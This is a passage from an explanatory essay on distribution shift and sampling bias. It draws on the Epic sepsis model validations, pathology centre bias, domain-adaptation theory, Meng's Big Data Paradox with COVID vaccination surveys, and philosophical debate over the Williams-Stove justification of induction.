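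These tests used patches from centres that were also in the training data, so they do not measure how much accuracy a diagnostic program would lose at a new hospital. A record of the centre does no harm unless the training sample links the centre to the diagnosis. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) varied this link using four collections of slides, each from two centres. They built training samples of a fixed size in which the association between centre and diagnosis rose in steps from none to complete. Halfway up this scale, in a balanced sample, one centre supplies three quarters of the slides with one diagnosis and one quarter of those with the other. The test slides had no association between centre and diagnosis.

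Accuracy generally fell as the association grew, and fell a lot for most combinations of model and collection. Two models trained on text as well as images lost little accuracy on breast cancer. When the association is strongest, some loss is unavoidable because nothing in the sample separates the diagnosis from the centre. Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard correction that adjusts the numbers for each centre's average and spread. It lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations and raised it in 14, and the researchers suggest that it sometimes removes useful information along with the centre's mark.

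Larger training sets do not seem to have solved the problem, according to *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026). Further training aimed at stain and scanner bias looks more promising, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends using matched scans for it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use health-record software from Epic Systems. The company developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

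Andrew Wong and colleagues published the best-known test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in 2021. They applied it to 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76–0.83. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model raised an alert for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the alerts were right.

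Epic rejected the conclusion. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as calling the set-up "hypothetical" because it left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. Epic also said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag more patients, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

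The objection about tuning is reasonable, since a score can mean different things at different hospitals. The objection about the threshold is weaker. The researchers chose a threshold within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed sepsis cases above 67%. A different threshold would not have changed the AUC of 0.63 either, because the AUC covers all thresholds. Finding the 183 patients would have taken 6,971 alerts, or about 38 per patient.

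*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites later tests of the same version with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses a more flexible type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version, while more than 100 organisations still had the first.

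Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To make the systems comparable, they set the threshold in each one to catch 60% of sepsis:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
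| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who set off an alarm | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version, which ran silently in the background, had AUCs of 0.65–0.84 at the same four systems, and the second did better at every one. But all four had adjusted the second version to their own patients, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from this adjustment and how much from the new model. The measured accuracy may also be slightly too high, because the study counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt staff to do both. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new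 model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

### Which of the four changes explains the gap?

The base rate cannot explain the fall in AUC from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63, because it does not affect the AUC. Much of the gap seems to come from a change in what the label meant. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the intervention. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides define sepsis differently. The link from input to label can therefore change without any difference between the patients, because the same patient at the same hospital can get different labels under the two definitions.

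Medical habits also affect the records. The first version used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often already suspect an infection when they prescribe them. A later University of Michigan study measured how much such information matters. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when the researchers used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the inputs encode the doctors' own suspicions.

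A shortcut of this kind can work at every hospital and still be useless as an early warning, which must come before the doctor suspects anything. Zech and colleagues describe the same problem with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these X-rays show the tube that doctors insert as treatment, so a network may learn to detect the tube and then miss patients who don't have one yet.

The mix of cases is the best explanation for the differences between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals, in which the model's first version did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. More sepsis cannot lower the AUC by itself, but it tends to go with sicker patients, whose other symptoms are harder to tell from sepsis. The 2026 figures also fit this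 explanation. The model was least accurate in Michigan and Oregon, where the data came from large specialist hospitals and sepsis more often began after the patient had left the emergency department.

At MetroHealth, the mix of patients affected the alarms' reliability more than the base rate did. Sepsis was less than half as common there as in Michigan, which should have made the alarms less reliable, but 20% of them were right, compared with 13% in Michigan. This was because only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis set off an alarm, compared with 17% in Michigan. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Michigan, with the mix of patients otherwise unchanged, just under 40% of its alarms would have been right.

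The definition of sepsis and the timing of the predictions therefore probably explain more of the original gap than the move to Michigan does. Nobody has tested the model with one factor changed at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### When a local rule is the right one

A rule that fails elsewhere may still be the best one for the place where the buyer learned it. Suppose half the papayas are soft in both the valley and the coastal market. In the valley, 90% of soft fruit and 20% of firm fruit is tasty. The coast sells a different variety, and there 20% of soft fruit and 90% of firm fruit is tasty. A buyer who learns a separate rule for each market misjudges 15% of the fruit in each. A buyer who pools the two notebooks without recording the market finds that 55% of both soft and firm fruit is tasty, concludes that softness is irrelevant, buys everything and misjudges 45%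 of the fruit in each market.

Pooling did not do such damage to the X-ray networks, but it did not clearly help the hospitals that supplied the data either. Adding NIH's 112,120 X-rays to Mount Sinai's raised the AUC at Mount Sinai from 0.802 to 0.805, and at NIH the pooled network scored slightly lower than the local one. Indiana had far too few pneumonia cases to train its own network, so the pooled network may well have been the best choice there.

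Thresholds also vary between hospitals, which is another reason for local fitting. Catching 60% of sepsis cases takes a threshold score of 37 at Emory and 14 in Michigan. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

Local data can also make a model worse, as they did for the wildlife cameras under ordinary training. Conditions can differ even within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through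 the images themselves. Pneumonia appeared in 41% of the ward X-rays and 33% of the emergency ones. A network trained only for Mount Sinai could therefore learn to treat the make of the machine as a sign of pneumonia, and would make errors if the hospital moved a machine from one department to the other.

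## Why the bias often stays hidden

The usual check on a learned rule is a random split. The buyer shuffles the records of 1,000 dry-season papayas, learns a rule from 800 and tests it on the other 200. "Soft means tasty" will get about 14% of the 200 wrong. This is a good estimate of the error on dry-season fruit from the same stalls, because shuffling makes the 200 a random sample of the 1,000. But both sets come from the same season, seller and place, so the test doesn't measure the error on wet-season fruit, where the rule is wrong half the time.

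A random split exposes a rule that has only memorised its examples, because the rule does badly on the 200 papayas it wasn't trained on. But the split can't reveal a fault that both parts share, even if the buyer repeats it many times. Ten different shuffles will all give errors near 14%, which makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes two ways a held-out test can mislead a hospital. A model's errors may be concentrated among kinds of patient who are rare in the test data but common where the hospital will use the model. Doctors also order the examination that reveals a disease for only some patients, so the training and test data both contain only patients a doctor chose to examine.

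### Overt and hidden bias

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum calls a bias overt if it shows in the recorded data, and hidden if nobody recorded the information needed to see it. The terms come from studies that compare treated with untreated people without assigning the treatment at random. Suppose the treated people had lower incomes before the treatment. If the researchers recorded income, they can adjust for the difference by comparing people with equal incomes. If the groups also differed in diet and nobody asked about it, the researchers can't adjust for diet in the same way.

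A buyer whose notebook records 60% soft fruit can see that a market with 20% is different. When wet-season fruit looks the same but tastes worse, the difference stays hidden unless the notebook has a column for the date. That column would make the bias overt, but the buyer still could not correct it without some wet-season fruit in the notebook.

Correcting the overt bias can make the buyer trust the sample too much. The adjusted sample matches the market on every recorded column because the buyer made it match, so the match is no evidence about the missing columns. Rosenbaum (2023), in *Can We Reliably Detect Biases that Matter in Observational Studies?*, makes the same point about treatment studies, where bias from unmeasured features remains a concern even after successful adjustment for the measured ones. Researchers can partly address this concern by collecting more information, or by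 showing that a small or moderate hidden bias would not change their conclusion.

### Two islands with the same dry season

Take again the two islands whose dry seasons are identical. In the wet season 90% of soft fruit is tasty on one island and 30% on the other, and the buyer, who has only a dry-season notebook, doesn't know which island this is. Let q be the probability that the buyer's rule calls a soft wet-season papaya tasty. It is the same on both islands, because the notebooks have the same distribution and the fruit looks the same. The error on soft wet-season fruit is then

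90% island: 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

30% island: 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Add one third of the first error to two thirds of the second, and q cancels:

(1/3)(0.9 − 0.8q) + (2/3)(0.3 + 0.4q) = 0.5

This weighted average is 50% for every rule, so at least one of the two errors must be 50% or more. A buyer who calls soft fruit tasty is wrong about 10% of it on one island and 70% on the other. Rejecting it gives errors of 90% and 30%, and tossing a coin gives 50% on both. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves more general results for every learner that has no labelled examples from the target.

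The buyer can break the tie by assuming that the link between softness and taste is the same all year. This rules out the 30% island, and the old rule then errs on only 10% of soft fruit. If the assumption is false, the rule errs on 70%. The buyer can't use the notebook to test the assumption. Ulichney and Coston make the same assumption in their method and say that it cannot be tested directly with observable data.

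An unchanged link is enough here because the notebook contains both soft and firm fruit. Ben David and colleagues prove that it is not enough in general. Suppose rain splits the skins of some papayas, and no split papaya ever appeared in the dry season. Split fruit may taste the same all year round, but the buyer still has no idea how it tastes. The sample also needs overlap with the target. Given both assumptions, Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives a simple guarantee:

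target error ≤ error on the sample's distribution / C

For each kind of fruit, divide its share in the sample's distribution by its share in the target, and let C be the smallest result. When the growers pick early, soft fruit goes from 60% to 20% and firm fruit from 40% to 80%, so the ratios are 3 and 0.5. The old error of 14% can therefore at most double, to 28%. (It actually rises to 18%.)

Tasting some wet-season fruit also breaks the tie, without any assumption about the link. Suppose the buyer tastes ten randomly chosen soft papayas and decides for the 90% island if at least seven are tasty. This rule is wrong only about 1% of the time on either island. Ten papayas are enough because there are only two possibilities and they are far apart. If the share of tasty fruit could be anything, the buyer would need almost 400 papayas to estimate it reliably to within five percentage points.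 *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that give a set of possible labels for each case. If the shift can take any form, such a method needs information that labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples do not determine, but that a labelled sample from the target does.

### Looking at the fruit without tasting it

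Unlabelled examples from the target are often easy to get. The buyer can squeeze every papaya on the wet-season stalls without buying any. Such examples reveal changes in the mix of inputs. After early picking, about ten papayas in fifty are soft instead of thirty, which is hard to miss. In the wet season, the count is still about thirty on both islands. An alarm based on the count would therefore go off after early picking, which raises the rule's error by four points, but not in the wet season, which raises it by 36 points.

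Even a more sophisticated statistic cannot detect a change in the labels if it is calculated from the inputs alone and their distribution stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that the distribution of any such statistic depends only on the distribution of the inputs. In the paper's simulations of such changes, all its monitoring measures stayed exactly the same.

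The limit also applies to a model's confidence in its own predictions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses confidence to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. If a model is 86% accurate on held-out source examples, the method finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 86% of them. The share of target examples above that level is the estimated accuracy on the target. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the buyer's confidence depends only on softness, and the wet season has the same share of soft fruit as the dry, so the method would again estimate 86% when the true figure is 50%. The paper proves that no method can avoid all such failures, because one can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the target only if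 the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible link from input to label.

Even when the inputs visibly change, the change can have more than one explanation. Suppose the buyer finds that only 20% of the fruit is soft. Perhaps the growers picked early and each kind of fruit tastes as before, which is a covariate shift. Or perhaps the crop is bad, while good and bad papayas each feel as they always did, which is a base-rate shift. In the dry season 87% of tasty papayas and 16% of bad ones were soft, so under the second explanation only 6% of the fruit can be tasty:

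| What stayed the same | All fruit that is tasty | Soft fruit that is tasty | Error of "soft means tasty" | Error of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The taste of soft and of firm fruit | 34% | 90% | 18% | 34% |
| The feel of tasty and of bad fruit | 6% | 26% | 16% | 6% |

The buyer should keep the old rule in the first case and buy nothing in the second, but can't tell which case it is by squeezing more fruit. Garg and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same ambiguity, in which any method that gives the right answer for one kind of shift gives the wrong answer for the other.

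Monitoring the inputs is still worthwhile, because a changed link often comes with changed inputs. For example, rain that makes fruit watery may also make it softer. A good monitor should also ignore harmless changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor for networks that make predictions from a new table of data without further training. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict the network's own predictions on a new batch, while staying right about a few labelled examples from the old distribution. If the batch resembles the old data, these two aims conflict and performance on the labelled examples drops. If the batch is unfamiliar, they hardly interfere, so the monitor raises an alarm when performance on the labelled examples is unusually good.

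Across 14 datasets, the monitor matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and was much less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. The evidence for it is mainly experimental, because the proof that it works covers only severe shifts and relies on a condition that failed on all ten datasets tested. The monitor uses no labels from the new batch, so it cannot detect a change in the link between inputs and labels either if the inputs stay the same.

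*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured both visible and hidden changes in real data, so we can check how closely they go together. It used records from 207 sites where towers track the carbon and water that ecosystems exchange with the air. Scientists want to predict these exchanges for places without towers, from 13 inputs such as air temperature and satellite readings. Soil and undergrowth also affect the exchanges, but global records of them are incomplete or missing. The paper tested models on later years at the same sites, on randomly chosen new sites and on the warmest sites.

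The inputs differed least from the training data in the later years and most at the warmest sites. Yet the link between the inputs and water loss changed markedly in both cases, and less at the random new sites. Comparing the inputs alone would therefore not have revealed the considerable change in the later years. Fries and colleagues could measure it only because they had the towers' readings for the test data, which are missing at a place without a tower.

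### Meng's identity

A hidden bias can cost a sample almost all its value. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of a sample average. For each of the N papayas in a crop, let R = 1 if it is in the sample and R = 0 if not, and let G be the answer of interest, here 1 for tasty and 0 for bad. Let f be the sampled fraction of the crop. With E for the average over the whole crop, the sample average is E(RG)/E(R), so

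sample average − true average = [E(RG) − E(R)E(G)] / E(R)

The numerator is the covariance of R and G, and the denominator is f. A covariance is a correlation, ρ, multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). With σ for that of G, dividing by f gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The formula holds for the seller who discarded 80% of the bad soft papayas. Half of the soft crop was tasty, so σ is 0.5, and 60% of that crop reached the display. The correlation between being displayed and being tasty is 0.82. The formula gives 0.82 × √(0.4/0.6) × 0.5 = 0.33, which matches the gap between the 83% that were tasty on display and the 50% that were tasty in the crop.

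The identity is algebraic and holds for any sample, as long as the recorded answers are correct. But nobody can calculate ρ from the sample, because every papaya in it has R = 1 and a correlation needs some with R = 0. Meng points out that this has to be so, since anyone who could calculate ρ from the sample could also calculate the sample's error. One can calculate ρ afterwards if the truth becomes known, as it does after an election.

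The identity also gives an effective sample size that takes bias into account. A simple random sample of n_eff papayas from a large crop has an expected squared error of σ²/n_eff. Setting this equal to the squared error of the biased sample,

σ²/n_eff = ρ² × ((1 − f)/f) × σ²

and σ cancels, leaving

n_eff = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Meng applies this to the American presidential election of 2016. Data from a large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and having an answer recorded in the survey, so Trump voters were slightly under-represented. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered with the same correlation, their effective sample size would be 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.005²), or about 400. The bias would be 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 400. An analyst who treated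 the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, meaning that more data makes analysts more confident in a wrong estimate.

A correlation of 0.005 can reflect strong selection, because the correlation also depends on the fraction sampled. Suppose the seller has a tiny stall and displays 1% of the tasty soft papayas and 0.2% of the bad ones. The preference for tasty fruit is still five to one, 83% of the display is still tasty and the error is still 33 points, but the correlation has dropped from 0.82 to 0.05. Meng's law of large populations, that the error grows with √N when measured in standard errors of a random sample, therefore applies only when ρ stays the same. If the sample size and the seller's preference don't change, a larger crop makes ρ smaller and leaves the error where it was.

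### A quarter of a million answers a week

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination gave researchers a rare chance to calculate ρ, because the CDC published counts of the doses given. By its count, 59.4% of American adults had received at least one dose by 15 May 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared such counts with three online surveys. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest with Facebook, the Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse survey, and the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos ran a much smaller one.

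| Survey | Answers | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | Random sample with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | about 8 people |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | about 12 people |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4.2 points | about 140 people |

The last column is calculated from σ²/n_eff, using the May errors and the CDC's 59.4%. It agrees with Bradley and colleagues' estimate that Delphi-Facebook had an effective sample size of fewer than ten in April. The figure for Axios-Ipsos is rough, since chance alone can move a survey of 1,000 people by a few points. The Axios-Ipsos margins of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while Household Pulse's almost never did. The CDC's counts also have errors, but these are too small to explain the gap. The journal version of the paper, *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly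 overestimated US vaccine uptake*, allows for a 5% error in the counts and still puts the Delphi-Facebook overestimate at 14–20 points.

For Delphi-Facebook, ρ was only about 0.01. But if the whole error came from who answered, the odds formula for the seller's display implies that the survey in effect counted vaccinated people 2.2 times as often as unvaccinated ones.

Some of this bias was visible. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and their share of Delphi-Facebook's sample was nearly 20 points too low even after weighting, which adjusted for age and gender but not education or race. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May, so much of its bias must have had another source. Bradley and colleagues suspect political partisanship, which is related both to vaccination and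 to answering surveys. Neither large survey asked about it, and the law forbids the Census Bureau from asking. Rural residents may also have been both less vaccinated and harder to reach online.

Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. When the researchers reweighted one round of Axios-Ipsos by age and gender only, as Delphi-Facebook did, its overestimate grew from one point to two, while Delphi-Facebook's was 11 at the time. Ipsos had recruited people by post and lent tablets to those without internet access. That round included only 21 such people, yet leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point.

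Nobody could have measured the error without the CDC's counts. No such count exists for most of what these surveys asked, such as whether people were willing to be vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of bias on those questions does not show that the answers are unbiased, though how far to trust a sample that can't be checked against a count is disputed.

### The survey team's reply

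In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the Delphi-Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They were replying to an earlier draft that had put the survey's effective sample size at 20. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said they had designed it to detect changes and compare places, and that the effective sample size for one question is a poor guide to that for another.

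Reinhart and Tibshirani's best example is ranking the states by vaccination rate, which a random sample of 20 Americans can't do. They simulated random samples of different sizes and checked how well each reproduced the CDC's ranking. To match their survey on 27 March 2021, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people, and by summer it needed 15,000–20,000. The survey's ranking agreed poorly with the CDC's in March, partly because the states' rates were still close together, but the rank correlation reached 0.8 by early May. The revised paper by Bradley and colleagues reports a similar improvement, from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May, so the two sides no longer disagree much about this.

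The two papers disagree more about trends. Bradley and colleagues found that ρ rose during the spring. Reinhart and Tibshirani showed that this can happen even if everyone's likelihood of answering stays the same. In their model, half the population is twice as likely to be vaccinated as the other half, and four times as likely to answer. Early on, 20% of the keen half and 10% of the reluctant half are vaccinated, so the true rate is 15%, but the survey estimate is 18%. Later, the figures are 80% and 40%, so the true rate is 60%, but the survey estimate is 72%. The error has grown from 3 points to 12 and ρ has nearly tripled, although everyone is as likely to answer as before.

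The example shows that the survey's sampling need not have got worse. But the survey would still overstate the trend, reporting a rise of 54 points when the true rate rose by 45. Bradley and colleagues had already noted that both large surveys exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign. If the bias in who answers is stable, a survey gets the direction and timing of a change right, but not its size.

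Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that people may give wrong answers. People embarrassed to be unvaccinated might claim to have had a dose, which would make the survey's estimate too high even with a perfect sample. Axios-Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had been vaccinated, with themselves as one possible answer. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that this may have made it easier to be honest. If some answers are wrong, ρ no longer measures selection alone, as Bradley and colleagues accept. The effective sizes still describe the accuracy of the estimates, because they depend only on the total error.

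Later comparisons in other countries found large errors too. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the international version of the Facebook survey typically had 25,000 respondents in India and overestimated vaccination there by an average of 37 points between May and September 2021. A survey with about 2,700 respondents overestimated it by 14 points. But a small sample does not in itself prevent errors. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two of them missed the CDC's figure.

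*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared vaccination rates from 34 German surveys with a benchmark for people aged 18–59. The typical error was 9.8 percentage points. In 29 surveys the error was larger than chance would explain, and 24 of these overestimated the rate. As in the American model, errors were smaller early in the vaccination campaign, with a median of 2.6 points. But seven of the eight early surveys underestimated the rate, which a constant surplus of vaccinated respondents cannot explain.

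## Is a sample trustworthy when nothing is known against it?

Unlike the vaccination surveys, most samples cannot be checked against an official count, and people usually trust them because they know of nothing wrong with them. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether that is a good enough reason.

The dispute grew out of a much older one over what justifies any conclusion about cases nobody has observed. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents David Hume's 1739 argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot justify such a conclusion, because supposing that nature will change its course involves no contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because any argument from experience already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Donald Williams, in 1947, and David Stove, in 1986, tried to escape the dilemma through mathematics, which cannot prove that the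 other papayas resemble the ones in the sample but can perhaps prove that they probably do.

### Counting the subsets of a barrel

Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend the Williams-Stove argument. They begin with a barrel of 100 balls, 99 of them red. Someone who knows only this should be 99% confident that the next ball out will be red. Williams reasoned in the same way about whole samples:

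1. Most large subsets of a population closely resemble it.
2. The sample is one of these subsets.
3. There is no reason to think that the sample is untypical.
4. So the sample probably resembles the population.

To illustrate the claim about subsets, Campbell and Franklin imagine a barrel of 100,000 balls, one third each blue, yellow and black. In over 99.9% of the possible selections of 1,000 balls, the share of blue balls is within five percentage points of one third. Even in the least favourable case, where half the balls are blue, the figure is above 99.8% however large the barrel is.

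If a sample is within five points of the population, the population is also within five points of the sample. By this argument, a buyer who has tasted 1,000 papayas and liked 62% of them can conclude that the share of tasty papayas on the island is probably between 57% and 67%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar result, but only for independent draws from the target distribution. The claim about subsets assumes nothing about how the buyer got the papayas. It is a fact about the many possible samples, and the dispute is about how they relate to the buyer's actual sample.

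### The ravens nobody sees

Campbell and Franklin quote critics who have objected since the 1940s that the argument works only for a random sample. Alice Ambrose wrote in 1948 that one would need assurance that every sample was equally likely to be drawn. Frederick Will wrote that same year that typical samples may be more numerous than atypical ones without turning up more often. In 1987 M. B. Brown objected that nothing shows that our observations come from a fair procedure, and that any evidence that they do would itself be inductive.

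Marcus Giaquinto gave an example, also in 1987. Suppose that many ravens are not black, but that these birds live in remote regions, are hard to spot and are easily mistaken for another species. People will then mostly see black ravens, so their sample will probably be untypical, even though most large sets of ravens are typical.

Campbell and Franklin reply that a person can trust a sample without knowing that it is fair, as long as they have no reason to think it biased. If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, a person can decide in advance to take ball number 85, or send a dog to fetch one, and still expect a red ball. They can no longer expect the dog to bring a red one if they learn that someone has trained it to avoid red.

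Their example for induction is a new kind of bird. An observer has seen 1,000 of them, all orange, and then learns that they came from a valley where every bird is orange, whatever colour its kind has elsewhere. The observer now has a reason to doubt the sample and must be less confident in the conclusion. The mere possibility of such a valley would not have been a reason for doubt. On this view, Giaquinto's raven watchers were reasonable but unlucky, and the argument was only meant to show that its conclusion was probable.

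Williams called the demand for a sample known to be unbiased "extortionate and self-contradictory", because one would have to know the population already to know that a sample matches it. This is a good answer to someone who wants proof that the sample is typical, but Ambrose asked for less. A buyer could number every papaya on the island and draw numbers from a hat, without knowing how any of the papayas tasted. Every subset of a given size would then have the same chance of being chosen.

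Campbell and Franklin think this demand is also too strong. They argue that someone who trusts a random sample reasons that most large random samples match the population and that this is one of them. If that inference is good, they say, so is the inference from "most large samples match". But one inference can be good when the other is not. Suppose the island sells 120,000 soft papayas a year, 1,000 a month at each of ten stalls. In the six dry months 90% of them are tasty, and in the six wet months 30%, so 60% are tasty over the year.

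| Possible samples of 1,000 soft papayas | How many there are | Share within five points of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1,000 from the whole year | a number with over 2,400 digits | more than 99.8% |
| All the fruit from one stall in one month | 120 | none |

A buyer who draws numbers from a hat gets a sample from the first row, while one who always shops at one stall for one month gets a sample from the second and will be wrong by 30 points. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, makes the general point that a biased method may never produce a representative sample, even though the overwhelming majority of large subsets are representative.

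Campbell and Franklin accept that a sampling method may only ever reach a small class of subsets. They hold that this doesn't matter to someone with no reason to think that class unusual, because probability is relative to what a person knows. This is consistent, but confidence in this sense doesn't ensure that the people who have it are usually right. If a thousand newcomers each tasted fruit from one stall for one month, knowing nothing about seasons, each could be more than 99% confident and they would all be wrong.

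Campbell and Franklin's rule also rewards buyers for not keeping records. A buyer who forgets that all the tasting took place in March has one fewer reason to doubt the sample. The rule requires people to take account of the reasons they have, but not to look for more.

### Is one stall in one month already a reason for doubt?

The papaya buyer knows that all the fruit came from one stall in one month, and the question is whether this is the kind of reason Campbell and Franklin have in mind. They discuss a similar case from Bipin Indurkhya, who argued that if all the ravens in a sample come from Australia, it would be unreasonable to draw conclusions about ravens worldwide, since colour may vary with the environment.

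Campbell and Franklin argue that logic gives no reason to expect a sample from one place or time to be untypical. Any reason would have to come from experience, and they think experience gives very little reason. Swans are white in some countries and black in others, and voting varies between suburbs, but snow is white and human blood is red everywhere. They conclude that drawing a sample from one place or time should reduce confidence slightly, and mainly when the sample concerns animals or people.

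For papayas a minor reduction seems too small, even by the standards of their own examples. They discuss a field trial of two crop varieties. If one variety grows in the left half of the field and the other in the right, they say we must reject the result, because the soil may be more fertile on one side. There is no need to worry if the two kinds of seed came in packets of different colours, since packet colour almost certainly has no effect on growth. If a possible difference in soil within a single field is enough to reject a trial, differences in soil and weather between valleys and months are enough to doubt a sample of papayas.

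The buyer does not need to know anything about papayas to doubt the sample. Campbell and Franklin say that someone who knows nothing about musical taste should still not survey it in a single suburb, because other cultural opinions vary from place to place. The newcomer in the textbook story has experience of other fruit, so presumably knows that fruit is better at some times of year than others. The studies of mandarins, mangoes and avocados strengthen this reason for doubt.

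The single stall is a further reason for doubt. Indurkhya imagined a sealed room that holds a million balls, each black or white. Someone inside passes a ball out through a slot, takes it back and passes out another. After 3,000 turns, 95% of the balls passed out have been black. Indurkhya thinks that no rational person would conclude much about the room, because the person inside could be using the same two balls over and over. Campbell and Franklin agree that one should hesitate, but their reason is that the circumstances are suspicious. They add that there could be an innocent explanation, since whoever filled the room may have tipped in the white balls first, leaving the black ones nearest the slot. A fruit seller is in much the same position as the person in the room, and has an obvious motive for choosing what the buyer tastes.

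Campbell and Franklin's evidence that samples from one place or time rarely mislead is also weaker than it looks. The colours of snow and blood hardly vary, so any sample would have given the right answer, but the buyer wants to estimate a percentage that may well vary. Their list of successful generalisations is itself a sample, and they picked the examples.

So the buyer has a reason for doubt, though it is harder to say how far their confidence should fall. In the table above it should fall to zero, but only someone who has already tasted fruit in several months could work that out. Campbell and Franklin give no method for calculating the drop.

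### Usually right, or right this time

Henderson considers the missing randomness less problematic than the argument's step from "samples usually match their populations" to "this sample, with this result, probably matches". Ian Hacking and Patrick Maher both argued that the second claim does not follow from the first.

Even a randomly drawn sample can be unlikely to reflect its source once its result is known. Suppose a market has 10,000 stalls. At 9,999 of them half the papayas are tasty, and at the remaining one 60% are. A buyer picks a stall at random, tastes 1,000 of its papayas at random, and likes 56% of them. More than 99.8% of random samples of this size are within five points of the stall's true figure, but this one is that close only if it came from the exceptional stall. A result of 56% is about 50 times as likely there as at an ordinary stall, but ordinary stalls are 9,999 times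 as common. The chance that this sample is within five points of its stall's true figure is therefore only about one in 200.

This buyer knows how common each kind of stall is, and Campbell and Franklin could treat that knowledge as a reason for doubt. But a buyer without it still needs starting probabilities to infer the kind of stall from the sample, and counting subsets doesn't provide them.

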